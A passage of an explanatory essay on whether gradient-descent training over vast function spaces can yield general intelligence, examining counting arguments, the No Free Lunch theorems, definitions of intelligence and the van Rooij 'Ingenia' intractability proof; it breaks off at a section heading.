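# Can optimising a fixed objective over a huge space of functions produce general intelligence?

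## The objection and what it takes for granted

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by example. Engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, choose a score for how well the function does at some task, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the score improves. The large language models behind today's chatbots were made this way. People have long disputed whether the same procedure can also produce general intelligence, meaning competence across the wide range of tasks that humans can do, including unfamiliar ones, without new training for each.

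One recurring objection starts from the description of training as a search. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, an explainer for lay readers, presents machine learning in general as a search over candidate models for one that does well by some metric. Objectors accept this description. At its strongest, their argument is that there are so many possible mappings from inputs to outputs that no physical process could examine more than a vanishing fraction of them, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The training procedure does not measure intelligence. It keeps whatever changes improve a single number chosen in advance, and nothing in this arrangement favours a mapping that reasons over one that scores well by some easier route. Objectors conclude that general intelligence could arise only through an accident too improbable to happen.

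Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) makes nearly the whole objection, parts of which others have argued separately. The article responded to news of a program that began with 100 candidate algorithms, each a random combination of mathematical operations, tested them on a simple image task and discarded the failures over many generations. Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and philosopher, objected that no search method is good for every problem, citing the No Free Lunch theorems (results that all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems). Eric Holloway added that "the search space is just too large" for randomised searching to find brand new solutions, and that optimising an objective function cannot yield fundamental insights. Both were criticising evolution-style search, which makes random changes and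 keeps the good ones. Engineers train neural networks differently, and how much of the argument applies to them depends heavily on that difference.

### What a training step does

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds other adjustable numbers, and applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, and the function space is the set of functions available to training.

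The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In a language model, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. Some training methods instead use a reward, where higher is better, and "objective" covers both. An objective is fixed in that someone specifies it before the search begins and the search does not change it.

The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

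For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w and b, and its output is w × input + b. It has a single training example, with input 2 and correct output 7. If w starts at 1 and b at 0, the output is 2, which is 5 too low, and the loss (the squared error) is 25. The rate of change of the loss is 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20 for w and 2 × (−5) = −10 for b, so increasing either one reduces the loss, and increasing w reduces it twice as fast. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 1 to 2 and b rises by 0.5 to 0.5. The output is now 4.5 and the loss has fallen to 6.25. A second step brings the output to 5.75 and the loss to about 1.56.

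Gradient descent found w and b by calculating which way to change both at once, rather than by trying random values. The Cold Takes explainer uses noughts and crosses to illustrate the random alternative, which starts with an arbitrary strategy, changes a few of its moves at random, keeps the new version if it beats the old one, and repeats. The same gradient descent calculation works for billions of parameters.

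If the steps in the toy case continue, w approaches 3 and b approaches 1. These values fit the example perfectly, but so do w = 0 and b = 7. For an input of 10, the first setting gives 31 and the second gives 7. Since both fit the example, the starting point and the form of the function determined which one the steps approached. A learner's preference among functions that fit the same examples equally well is its inductive bias. Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data, and it depends on whether that preference suits the task.

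### How large the space is

The simplest functions to count are Boolean ones, which take a string of n bits and return yes or no. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses them as a model system for studying how networks generalise. There are 2^n possible inputs, and a function can assign either output to each one independently, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. That makes 16 functions for two bits and about 4.3 billion for five. Ten bits are barely enough to encode a black-and-white picture three pixels square, but they allow 2^1024 functions, or roughly 1.8 × 10^308. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80.

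Each training example rules out half of the remaining functions, but this alone doesn't help a learner predict new inputs. After 1,000 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, 2^24 functions remain, nearly 17 million, and exactly half of them output yes on any input not yet covered. A learner that treated all functions as equally likely would know no more about the next input after a thousand examples than it did at the start. This is the strongest form of the objection, and the arithmetic is right.

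The size of the space does not settle the matter. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, calls this type of reasoning a counting argument, in which someone counts the possible states of something, observes that very few of them work, and concludes that no process could find one. According to Gyges, the flaw is the assumption that the search draws states at random. If working solutions resemble other working solutions, a search can move from one to the next, and it hardly matters how many useless states surround them. A lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until it opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 50 trials, even though the number of combinations is the same.

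Holloway's own illustration, a word game, supports this. A player can turn CAT into DOG by changing one letter at a time and passing only through English words (COT, then COG), but no such simple route leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION, because there are too few intermediate words. Whether training networks runs into a similar shortage of intermediate steps has to be studied in the networks themselves, since the number of possible functions doesn't settle it.

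### Three meanings of "random functions"

People who call training a search through random functions may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different answer. In the strict sense, a random function is drawn with equal probability from all possible functions, so a learner can't use its value at one input to predict its value at another.

The claim may be that the target function, the mapping that the learner is meant to find, is arbitrary in this way. A telephone directory is nearly arbitrary, because memorising half of it doesn't help anyone guess the other half. Whether speech, pictures or chess are like a directory is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on which machine does the learning.

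Or the claim may be that the functions a network can express are a random mix, so that choosing parameters at random amounts to drawing from the 2^1024 functions with equal probability. Researchers can test this by setting parameters at random and examining the resulting functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024), subtitled "Random Networks are not Random Functions", contradicts the claim.

The remaining possibility is that the loss varies arbitrarily with the parameters. If it jumps about without pattern, or stays flat until the parameters are almost right, the slope at the current position doesn't show where a solution is. This can happen even when the target is orderly. The solution to the silent lock is only five digits long, but getting some of them right gives no sign of progress. So evidence that the world has patterns refutes the claim about targets but not the claim about the loss.

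### The premises

With these claims apart, the objection becomes a short argument whose steps one can test.

1. The space of functions has no useful structure. Functions that generalise lie scattered among those that merely fit the training data, and neither the task nor the network favours them.
2. The score gives no direction before the search has nearly found a solution.
3. A fixed objective rewards something narrower than intelligence.
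4. Therefore training would reach general intelligence only by luck.

The complaints that the targets and networks are arbitrary belong under premise 1, and the complaint that the loss is arbitrary belongs under premise 2. The objection's references to luck come from these two premises. Premise 3 is a different kind of complaint, because it would apply even if the search always found the best-scoring function. It claims that this function would not be intelligent.

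A person can therefore hold premise 3 and reject the other two. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles that many laboratories use to test AI systems, does roughly this in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that "by fixing the task, you remove the need to handle uncertainty and novelty", and he takes intelligence to be the ability to handle them. He relies on what he calls the shortcut rule, which says that optimising a single measure achieves it at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. His example is chess, which the psychologist Allen Newell proposed as a goal for AI in the 1970s because he thought a machine able to play well would need perception, reasoning and the capacity to study. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. Yet in the same chapter Chollet describes the world as endless recombination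 of a small stock of patterns, and grants that gradient descent is decent at extracting abstractions from data. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with a space that has no structure or a score that gives the search no direction.

The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes a different complaint, that the objective is more indiscriminate than narrow. A network that learns to predict the moves in every recorded chess game will learn the blunders of weak players along with the play of grandmasters, because predicting either one lowers the loss. The records run to several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a leading chess engine, fits in three or four megabytes, so most of what the network learns to lower the loss has nothing to do with winning. A commenter replied that checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, so even a weak judge can train a stronger model by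 rejecting its bad answers. That is a fair reply to a complaint about next-word prediction, but it replaces one fixed objective with another, and Chollet's argument would apply to the new one as well.

The conclusion also does not follow from premise 3, because scoring well on a narrow objective can require broad abilities. Newell bet that this was true of chess, and he was wrong because there was an easier way to play well. That does not show that every fixed objective has an easier way to score well, or that gradient descent would arrive at it.

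### What "can ever" asks

The objection uses "can" to refer variously to possibility, likelihood and the resources required. Possibility is the easiest to grant. A computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so a network of a given size has a finite number of settings. The blog post *Gradient based learning and black box optimization* points out that trying them all would be guaranteed to find a low loss, given enough resources and a network able to express the answer. In practice this is hopeless, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a modest language model of 7 billion parameters would have 2^7,000,000,000 settings, a number more than two billion digits long. If any of those settings is generally intelligent, trying them all would eventually reach it but might not single it out, since it need not have the lowest loss, so premise 3 would still stand even with unlimited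 computing power.

Published arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible often support only a weaker claim. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes this criticism of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. He thinks they show at most that this is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, so it remains logically possible, and other techniques might work. Similarly, premises 1 and 2, if true, make success extremely unlikely or extremely resource-intensive, but not logically impossible.

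### What would count as general intelligence

The answer also depends on what one is looking for. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of earlier definitions into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one rather complex environment and fails in all the others. It scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which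 actions led to reward after which observations.

Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no computer could simulate, partly because most environments in the unrestricted space would have little structure for an agent to learn from. They thus concede something like premise 1 for the unrestricted space, but they define intelligence over only part of it and give simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this weighting and its appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

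The other feature concerns the objective. An agent that maximises reward has a fixed goal, which Legg and Hutter call "not particularly limiting", since anything can trigger the reward, from winning a game to solving a puzzle. Υ is itself a single fixed number, and on their definition an agent that maximised it would be as intelligent as an agent can be. Premise 3 is therefore false of at least one fixed objective, so it has to be a claim about the objectives that engineers can actually use. Υ is not among them, because no program can compute K.

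Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects a universal scale of this kind and ties general intelligence to the range of tasks that humans handle. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the tasks. He considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence, because enough data or hand-coded knowledge can produce any level of skill. He writes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless it requires acquiring skills across a broad range, and because of that exception premise 3 could still be true. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency, while accepting that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

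In Chollet's formal scheme, the algorithm that trains a game-playing network is the "intelligent system", and the finished network is only a "skill program", a record of what the system could do at that moment. On a strict reading, any intelligence belongs to the search, which cannot produce it in the network. A trained network that picks up unfamiliar tasks from a few examples in its input, with its parameters unchanged, is hard to classify in this scheme, and one could reasonably count it as a learning system in its own right. Even then, people who agree about every task it performs could still disagree about whether it has general intelligence. Someone who asks only for competence on unfamiliar tasks would say it does, while someone who follows Chollet would first want to know how much data it took to reach that competence.

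## The view that no learner succeeds without prior assumptions

The No Free Lunch theorems, which Bartlett cited, are a modern version of an old philosophical problem. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience never logically guarantees what will happen next. The sun has risen every day so far, but it could fail to rise tomorrow without any contradiction. Anyone who expects it to rise is relying on an assumption that the observations alone do not supply.

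In the 1990s David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute and others proved mathematical counterparts of this for computer programs. Wolpert's theorem on learning is about guessing a function's values at inputs the program has not seen. His theorem on optimisation, proved with William Macready, is about finding an input where a function has a good value. Training a neural network involves both problems, but the two theorems need separate treatment because a network that has only memorised its examples has a low loss and doesn't generalise.

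### The theorem on learning

A learning algorithm here is any rule that takes training examples and returns a guess at the whole target function. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) scored algorithms only on inputs outside the training set. He showed that for any two algorithms, loosely speaking, each has the lower expected error on as many target functions as the other.

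*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule has to specify a guess for seven situations (one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third), so there are 2^7 = 128 rules. Each rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. Averaged over the histories, each rule is right half the time, so a rule that predicts more of the same does no better than one that always predicts a change.

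The theorem also covers methods for choosing between algorithms. Engineers often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data, testing several algorithms on it and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well. He admits that targets on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to construct, and that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

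### Why equal probabilities prevent learning

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version of the theorem by counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are k^n functions. Once a learner has seen the correct outputs for m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still agree with these. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves n−m−1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the remaining functions give that output. This number is the same for all k possible outputs, so each has an equal share of the remaining functions.

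Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, in which only the remainder after division by 19 counts (so 18 + 2 = 1). A learner sees that a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three observations and gives 9 at 0. It equals x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), and the added product is zero at exactly the three observed inputs. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0.

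The size of a family of functions can't settle the choice between the line and the cubic. A function chosen from a small family will probably do about as well on new data as it did on the training data, and this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² also form a family of 361. Picking that family feels like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues constructed it from the cubic they already had, but the three observations give no reason to prefer either family. If the true function is the line, the family of lines works and the family of cubics usually can't fit the data at all, and the reverse holds if the true function is the cubic. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe general rule either. A function that equals 0 for inputs from 0 to 9 and 10 for all larger inputs is very easy to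 describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

A learner that starts with no preference among functions cannot generalise from its observations, although starting this way might seem more cautious. A Bayesian statistician begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate function, and updates it as evidence arrives. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every function is equally probable, the observations only eliminate the functions that disagree with them, and the outcome is the same as with the ten-bit functions in the previous section. The probability that 0 goes to 0 stays at 1/19 after the three observations.

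Testing on fresh data doesn't help. Suppose the statistician draws functions at random from those that fit the three observations, tests each on five more inputs, and keeps drawing until one passes. About one in 2.5 million will pass. The function that passes is right on eight inputs, but on each of the other eleven its chance of being right is still 1/19.

A uniform prior over functions is a strong belief about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back to George Boole, who in 1854 considered a bag in which each ball is as likely to be black as white. If a separate coin toss settled each ball's colour, drawing three white balls is no reason to expect a fourth. But one can also be neutral by treating every *proportion* of white balls as equally likely. Then, after three white balls, the probability that the next is white is 4/5. Both priors are uniform, but only the second allows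 learning. Someone who spreads belief evenly over functions is assuming, as in the coin-toss case, that the value at one input is no evidence about the value at another.

### The theorem on optimisation

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for a point with a good score by choosing points one at a time and receiving a score for each. They proved that all such programs perform identically when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to points.

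The smallest interesting case has three points, a, b and c, each with a score of 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, and seven of them have a 1 for at least one point. The table gives the number of points a search has to check before it finds a 1, for two orders of checking the points.

| Scores at a, b, c | Checking a, then b, then c | Checking c, then a, then b |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
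| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take 11/7 evaluations on average (about 1.57), as do the other four. Adapting the order to the results makes no difference. A search that begins at a continues only if it finds a 0 there, which leaves three functions, of which two have a 1 at b and two have a 1 at c. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of points and scores. Averaged over all functions, a program that climbs towards higher scores is therefore no better at finding a maximum than one that moves towards lower scores, a result that Wolpert and Macready expected readers to find hard to accept.

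In their theorem, Wolpert and Macready compare programs by the number of *distinct* points they evaluate, so returning to a point already checked does not count against a program. They also assume that the program learns about the function only through the scores. Evolutionary algorithms fit this description, so Bartlett was applying the theorem to the kind of program it covers. Gradient descent, as engineers use it on networks, does not quite fit, because it also uses the formula for the loss to calculate a direction. The theorem on learning, by contrast, applies to any rule that turns training data into predictions, however the rule works internally.

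Another reason to treat the two theorems separately is that almost all functions are nearly impossible to learn but easy to optimise, as English shows in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*. These functions are highly random, meaning that no program much shorter than a full list of their values can generate them. Good values are as common as bad ones and spread evenly among them, so random sampling soon finds some. With 459 random tries, the chance of hitting at least one value in the best 1 per cent is 99 per cent, whether the function has a million points or 2^1024. The hardest functions to optimise have a single good point and equally bad scores everywhere else, and are among the simplest to describe. Any search must check half the points on average to find the good one.

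Holloway's complaint that the search space is "just too large" therefore doesn't follow from the theorem on optimisation. If only one parameter setting in 10^30 were intelligent, finding a setting in the best 1 per cent would not be enough, but the search would be hard only if the loss resembled the silent lock from the previous section. The theorem averages over all functions, so it doesn't show whether this particular loss does.

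### Bounds on favourable problems

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) later strengthened this view. It builds on Montañez's earlier theorem that only a small share of search problems can greatly favour any one algorithm. The paper describes machine learning as a search through a finite set of candidates for members of a target set. An "information resource", such as the training data together with the method for scoring candidates, guides the search.

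Let p be the proportion of candidates that belong to the target, which is also the chance of success with one random guess. Let q be the algorithm's average chance of success per guess when a particular information resource guides it. The bias is the amount by which q, averaged over a collection of resources, exceeds p. The theorem then limits the share of resources in that collection that give the algorithm a success rate of at least q_min:

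share ≤ (p + bias) / q_min

The reason is that only a limited share of success rates can be far above their average. If the target is a single candidate among a million, the bias is zero, and the minimum acceptable success rate is one half, then at most two in every million information resources can reach that rate. Bias is also provably conserved. An algorithm's bias sums to zero over all possible targets of the same size, so favouring some targets means disfavouring others.

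Montañez and colleagues point out that their bound holds for any collection of information resources, so it doesn't require averaging over every conceivable problem. This makes the bound more general, but the bias term limits how much it helps an objector. If the average success rate over the collection is already one half, then p + bias is one half, and the bound allows every resource in the collection to be good enough. The bound is severe for a search with no bias, but the objector would still have to show that training a neural network is such a search. Montañez and colleagues summarise their result by saying that all successful machine learning depends on a positive relation between the target and the information that guides the search.

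### Can experience supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learners also need prior assumptions to learn from experience which assumptions to make, whether the learner is an engineer who reuses a method that has worked on a hundred problems or a species that may have evolved useful expectations. They imagine a series of N problems, in each of which the learner eventually sees the whole target function. They number all the possible functions, so a series of problems becomes a list of numbers, and predicting the next problem's function becomes predicting the next number. The counting proof then applies again. However many problems a learner has solved, every function comes next in an equal share of the possible continuations. If the first thousand targets were all straight lines, a learner with no initial preference among series would have no reason to expect another line.

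They illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes some fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x when given x. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the founding population contains all functions in equal proportions, 1 creature in 19 survives each day. After three days, 1 in 6,859 of the original creatures remains, and all the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. When a new number arrives on the fourth day, again only 1 in 19 survives, because selection has left the creatures no better prepared for a new number than their ancestors were.

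Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner could not acquire its first preference by learning, but they don't conclude that evolution or machine learning is hopeless. They write that in real chemistry, molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones, so no actual population would start out uniform. They propose a preference for short programs, known as Solomonoff induction.

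### From the theorems to the objection

The objection claims that gradient descent could reach general intelligence only by luck. To draw that conclusion from these theorems, it must also assume that the problems a machine will meet are a fair sample of all possible problems, or at least have a certain symmetry. For optimisation, the symmetry is that each function must be as likely as any function made by shuffling its scores among the points. A set of equally likely functions has this symmetry when it is closed under permutation, meaning it contains every rearrangement of each of its members.

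In the three-point case, suppose that exactly one point has a 1 and that it is equally likely to be any of the three. The set of possible functions is closed under permutation, and every search order takes two evaluations on average to find the 1. Now suppose that the scores never decrease from a to c. The possible functions that contain a 1 are 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1, and this set is not closed under permutation. A search that starts at c always finds a 1 on its first evaluation, while one that goes from a to b to c needs two evaluations on average if the three functions are equally likely.

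Real tasks are unlikely to have this symmetry. A closed set that included recognising cats in photographs would also have to include every task that assigned the same number of yes and no answers to those photographs in a different arrangement. In nearly all of those tasks, the answers follow no pattern. People can't learn such tasks from examples either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still have general intelligence. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, similarly argues that the theorems don't rule out general intelligence, because a machine has to perform well only in our universe, which is far from random.

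The theorem on learning also depends on how one measures error. It holds when a guess is counted as either right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) showed that it fails for other measures, such as squared error. If the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a learner that always guesses one half has a squared error of 0.25 each time, while one that guesses 0 or 1 averages 0.5. This exception does little to weaken the theorem's conclusion, since the first learner gains its advantage without using any data.

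Wolpert uses a uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool, and writes that "in no sense" should anyone take the theorems as advocating it. But he also rejects the reply that the theorems are irrelevant because the world has structure, since different kinds of structure favour different algorithms. If one averages over all possible probability distributions on problems, instead of over the problems themselves, every algorithm again performs equally well. Wolpert and Macready had concluded in 1997 that structure is a reason to choose an algorithm only if one knows what the structure is and the algorithm reflects it. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert applied the same reasoning to back-propagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. He concluded that anyone who uses it to fit training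 data is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He asks the user of an algorithm to show that the true distribution of problems favours it. They answer that he gives no good reason to weight all situations equally, or even to suppose that some objective distribution generates learning problems. They also argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model the user supplies. One can prove that such a method does well relative to the model, and choosing the model is a separate decision that depends on the problem.

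This argument is about whether anyone can prove in advance that an algorithm suits the world, so the objection should not depend on who wins it. An algorithm may suit the world without such a proof, and the match may still have a cause. Wolpert and Macready write that without built-in knowledge of the problem, success relies on a "fortuitous matching" between algorithm and problem. This is close to the objector's talk of luck, but they mean that there is no formal assurance of success. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that Wolpert said in 1996 that he was not claiming all algorithms to be equivalent in practice. An objector who uses the theorems to show that the space of functions has no useful structure is arguing in a circle, because the uniform average in the theorems already assumes this.

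If the theorems ruled out general intelligence in a trained network, they would also rule it out in any brain that learns by a definite rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention a possible way out: the theorems cover only formal rules, and perhaps everyday human reasoning involves something irreducibly informal. Someone could defend that, but it would be a claim about human minds that doesn't depend on the size of the function space.

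### What survives

A weaker result does not rely on an average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. If each answer is yes or no, one such situation is that the true answer for every input the learner has not seen is the opposite of its prediction. A second learner that always guesses this function, whatever the data, gets everything right. So to predict better than chance, a learner must start with a preference for some functions over others, which data can refine but not entirely supply. The same preference will make it fail in other situations.

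This leaves open where the preference comes from, but it need not be strong. Suppose one creature in a thousand in the founding population computes f(x) = x, and the rest are a uniform mixture as before. After the same three days, about 87 per cent of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and on the fourth day about 88 per cent of the population survives instead of 5 per cent. If only one creature in a million had started with that function, then after six days of selection about 98 per cent of the population would survive the seventh.

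The direction of the preference matters much more. If the favoured one in a thousand had computed the cubic instead, they would still have made up 87 per cent of the survivors after three days. But they would all die on the fourth day if given any new number. Fewer than 1 in 100 of all the survivors would then live through that day, a far lower share than in a population with no preference.

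## The view that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable

The No Free Lunch theorems limit what a learner can infer from its data, however long it spends computing. A separate argument is that finding a program that behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation, even if such a program exists and the learner has perfect examples of human behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a formal proof.

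Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She and her co-authors accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not rule out a thinking machine in principle. They object to claims that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and close, and to psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind. Three of them had already studied a related problem in *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), in which Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij analysed the task of a scientist who observes a system's behaviour and tries to infer the mental processes behind it. The 2024 paper instead considers an engineer who observes the behaviour and tries to build something that reproduces it.

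### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of its input, n. If the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, the method runs in polynomial time, and a problem that such a method can solve is called tractable. When n is 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps. A method that needs 2^n steps takes about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take 40,000 years on a computer running a billion billion steps per second.

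Some problems seem hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle seems to involve trying many possibilities. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, which implies that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

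Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, which turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. Suppose a machine squares numbers quickly. It can also multiply quickly, because a × b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4. For 7 × 3, the machine squares 10 and 4, and (100 − 16) / 4 = 21. So a proof that multiplication is slow would also show that squaring is slow. This reasoning requires a machine that can square any number. A machine that squares only powers of ten could handle the 10 but not the 4, so it could be fast even if multiplication were slow.

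### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to build a system that behaves like a person. They give her much better conditions than real engineers have. She can repeatedly draw examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. She can use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They assume that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a suitable program is certain to exist. She also only has to meet a very low standard of success.

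They call her problem AI-by-Learning, and define it with these symbols:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is a behaviour, written as a string of m bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s.
- 𝒟 is the distribution from which Dr Ingenia draws her pairs of s and b.
- A is an algorithm that takes a situation and returns a behaviour, L_A is a program that describes it, and K is the maximum length of that program.

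Given K and a way of drawing samples from 𝒟, she has to find, with probability at least δ(n), a program L_A no longer than K whose algorithm satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must exceed it. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1.5625 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, an algorithm that succeeded 1.5725 per cent of the time would be good enough, and Dr Ingenia would need to find such an algorithm in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts.

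The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that every candidate algorithm runs quickly, so any difficulty comes from finding a good one. Their "Ingenia theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even under this assumption.

### The proof

The reduction starts from an artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and also receives a number k. There is a promise that one of two cases holds:

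1. Some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of length at most k is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to δ(n) above).

The solver has to determine which case holds. In the second case, the possible advantage over guessing is tiny. If δ is one half and n is 10,000, it is 1/2^100. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, despite how different they are. After a great many programs have failed, a perfect one may still exist.

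Suppose Dr Ingenia has a method M that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Someone could use M on any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, so a random guess is right half the time.
2. Run M on samples from the distribution to get a program.
3. Test the program on new samples and count its correct answers.
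4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best result, because M may fail on most runs.
5. If the best program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

In the first case, a perfect program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) chance of finding a program that beats guessing. In the second case, no program of the permitted length can do well, so the answer is wrong only if a program passes the tests by luck. For example, suppose one run in a hundred succeeds and the resulting program is right 51 per cent of the time. Then 700 runs, with 250,000 test samples for each, give the correct answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The number of runs and samples grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no fast solution exists, M can't exist either.

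### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude about present systems

Because engineers use fast methods or stop slow ones early, van Rooij and colleagues infer that no existing system solves AI-by-Learning, even to the low standard set for Dr Ingenia. They call these systems "decoys" that may look impressive but give wrong answers in exponentially many situations. In their view, anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite studies in which stricter tests exposed errors unlike those people make, and one that attributed apparent jumps in ability to the researchers' choice of metric.

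They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning, perception and other broad abilities, since each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because fast methods for making all the pieces and joining them would together be a fast method for making the whole.

The tests that van Rooij and colleagues cite do not establish that present systems fail the standard. A system can make strange mistakes and still do far better than chance, which is all that AI-by-Learning requires. They also accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, and expect the computation required to become astronomical at the complexity of real life. But NP-hardness concerns how the computation grows with the length of the situation, and does not establish the length at which it becomes infeasible. Their verdict on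 present systems therefore depends on the theorem, and on whether it applies to human behaviour at all.

### Two meanings of one distribution

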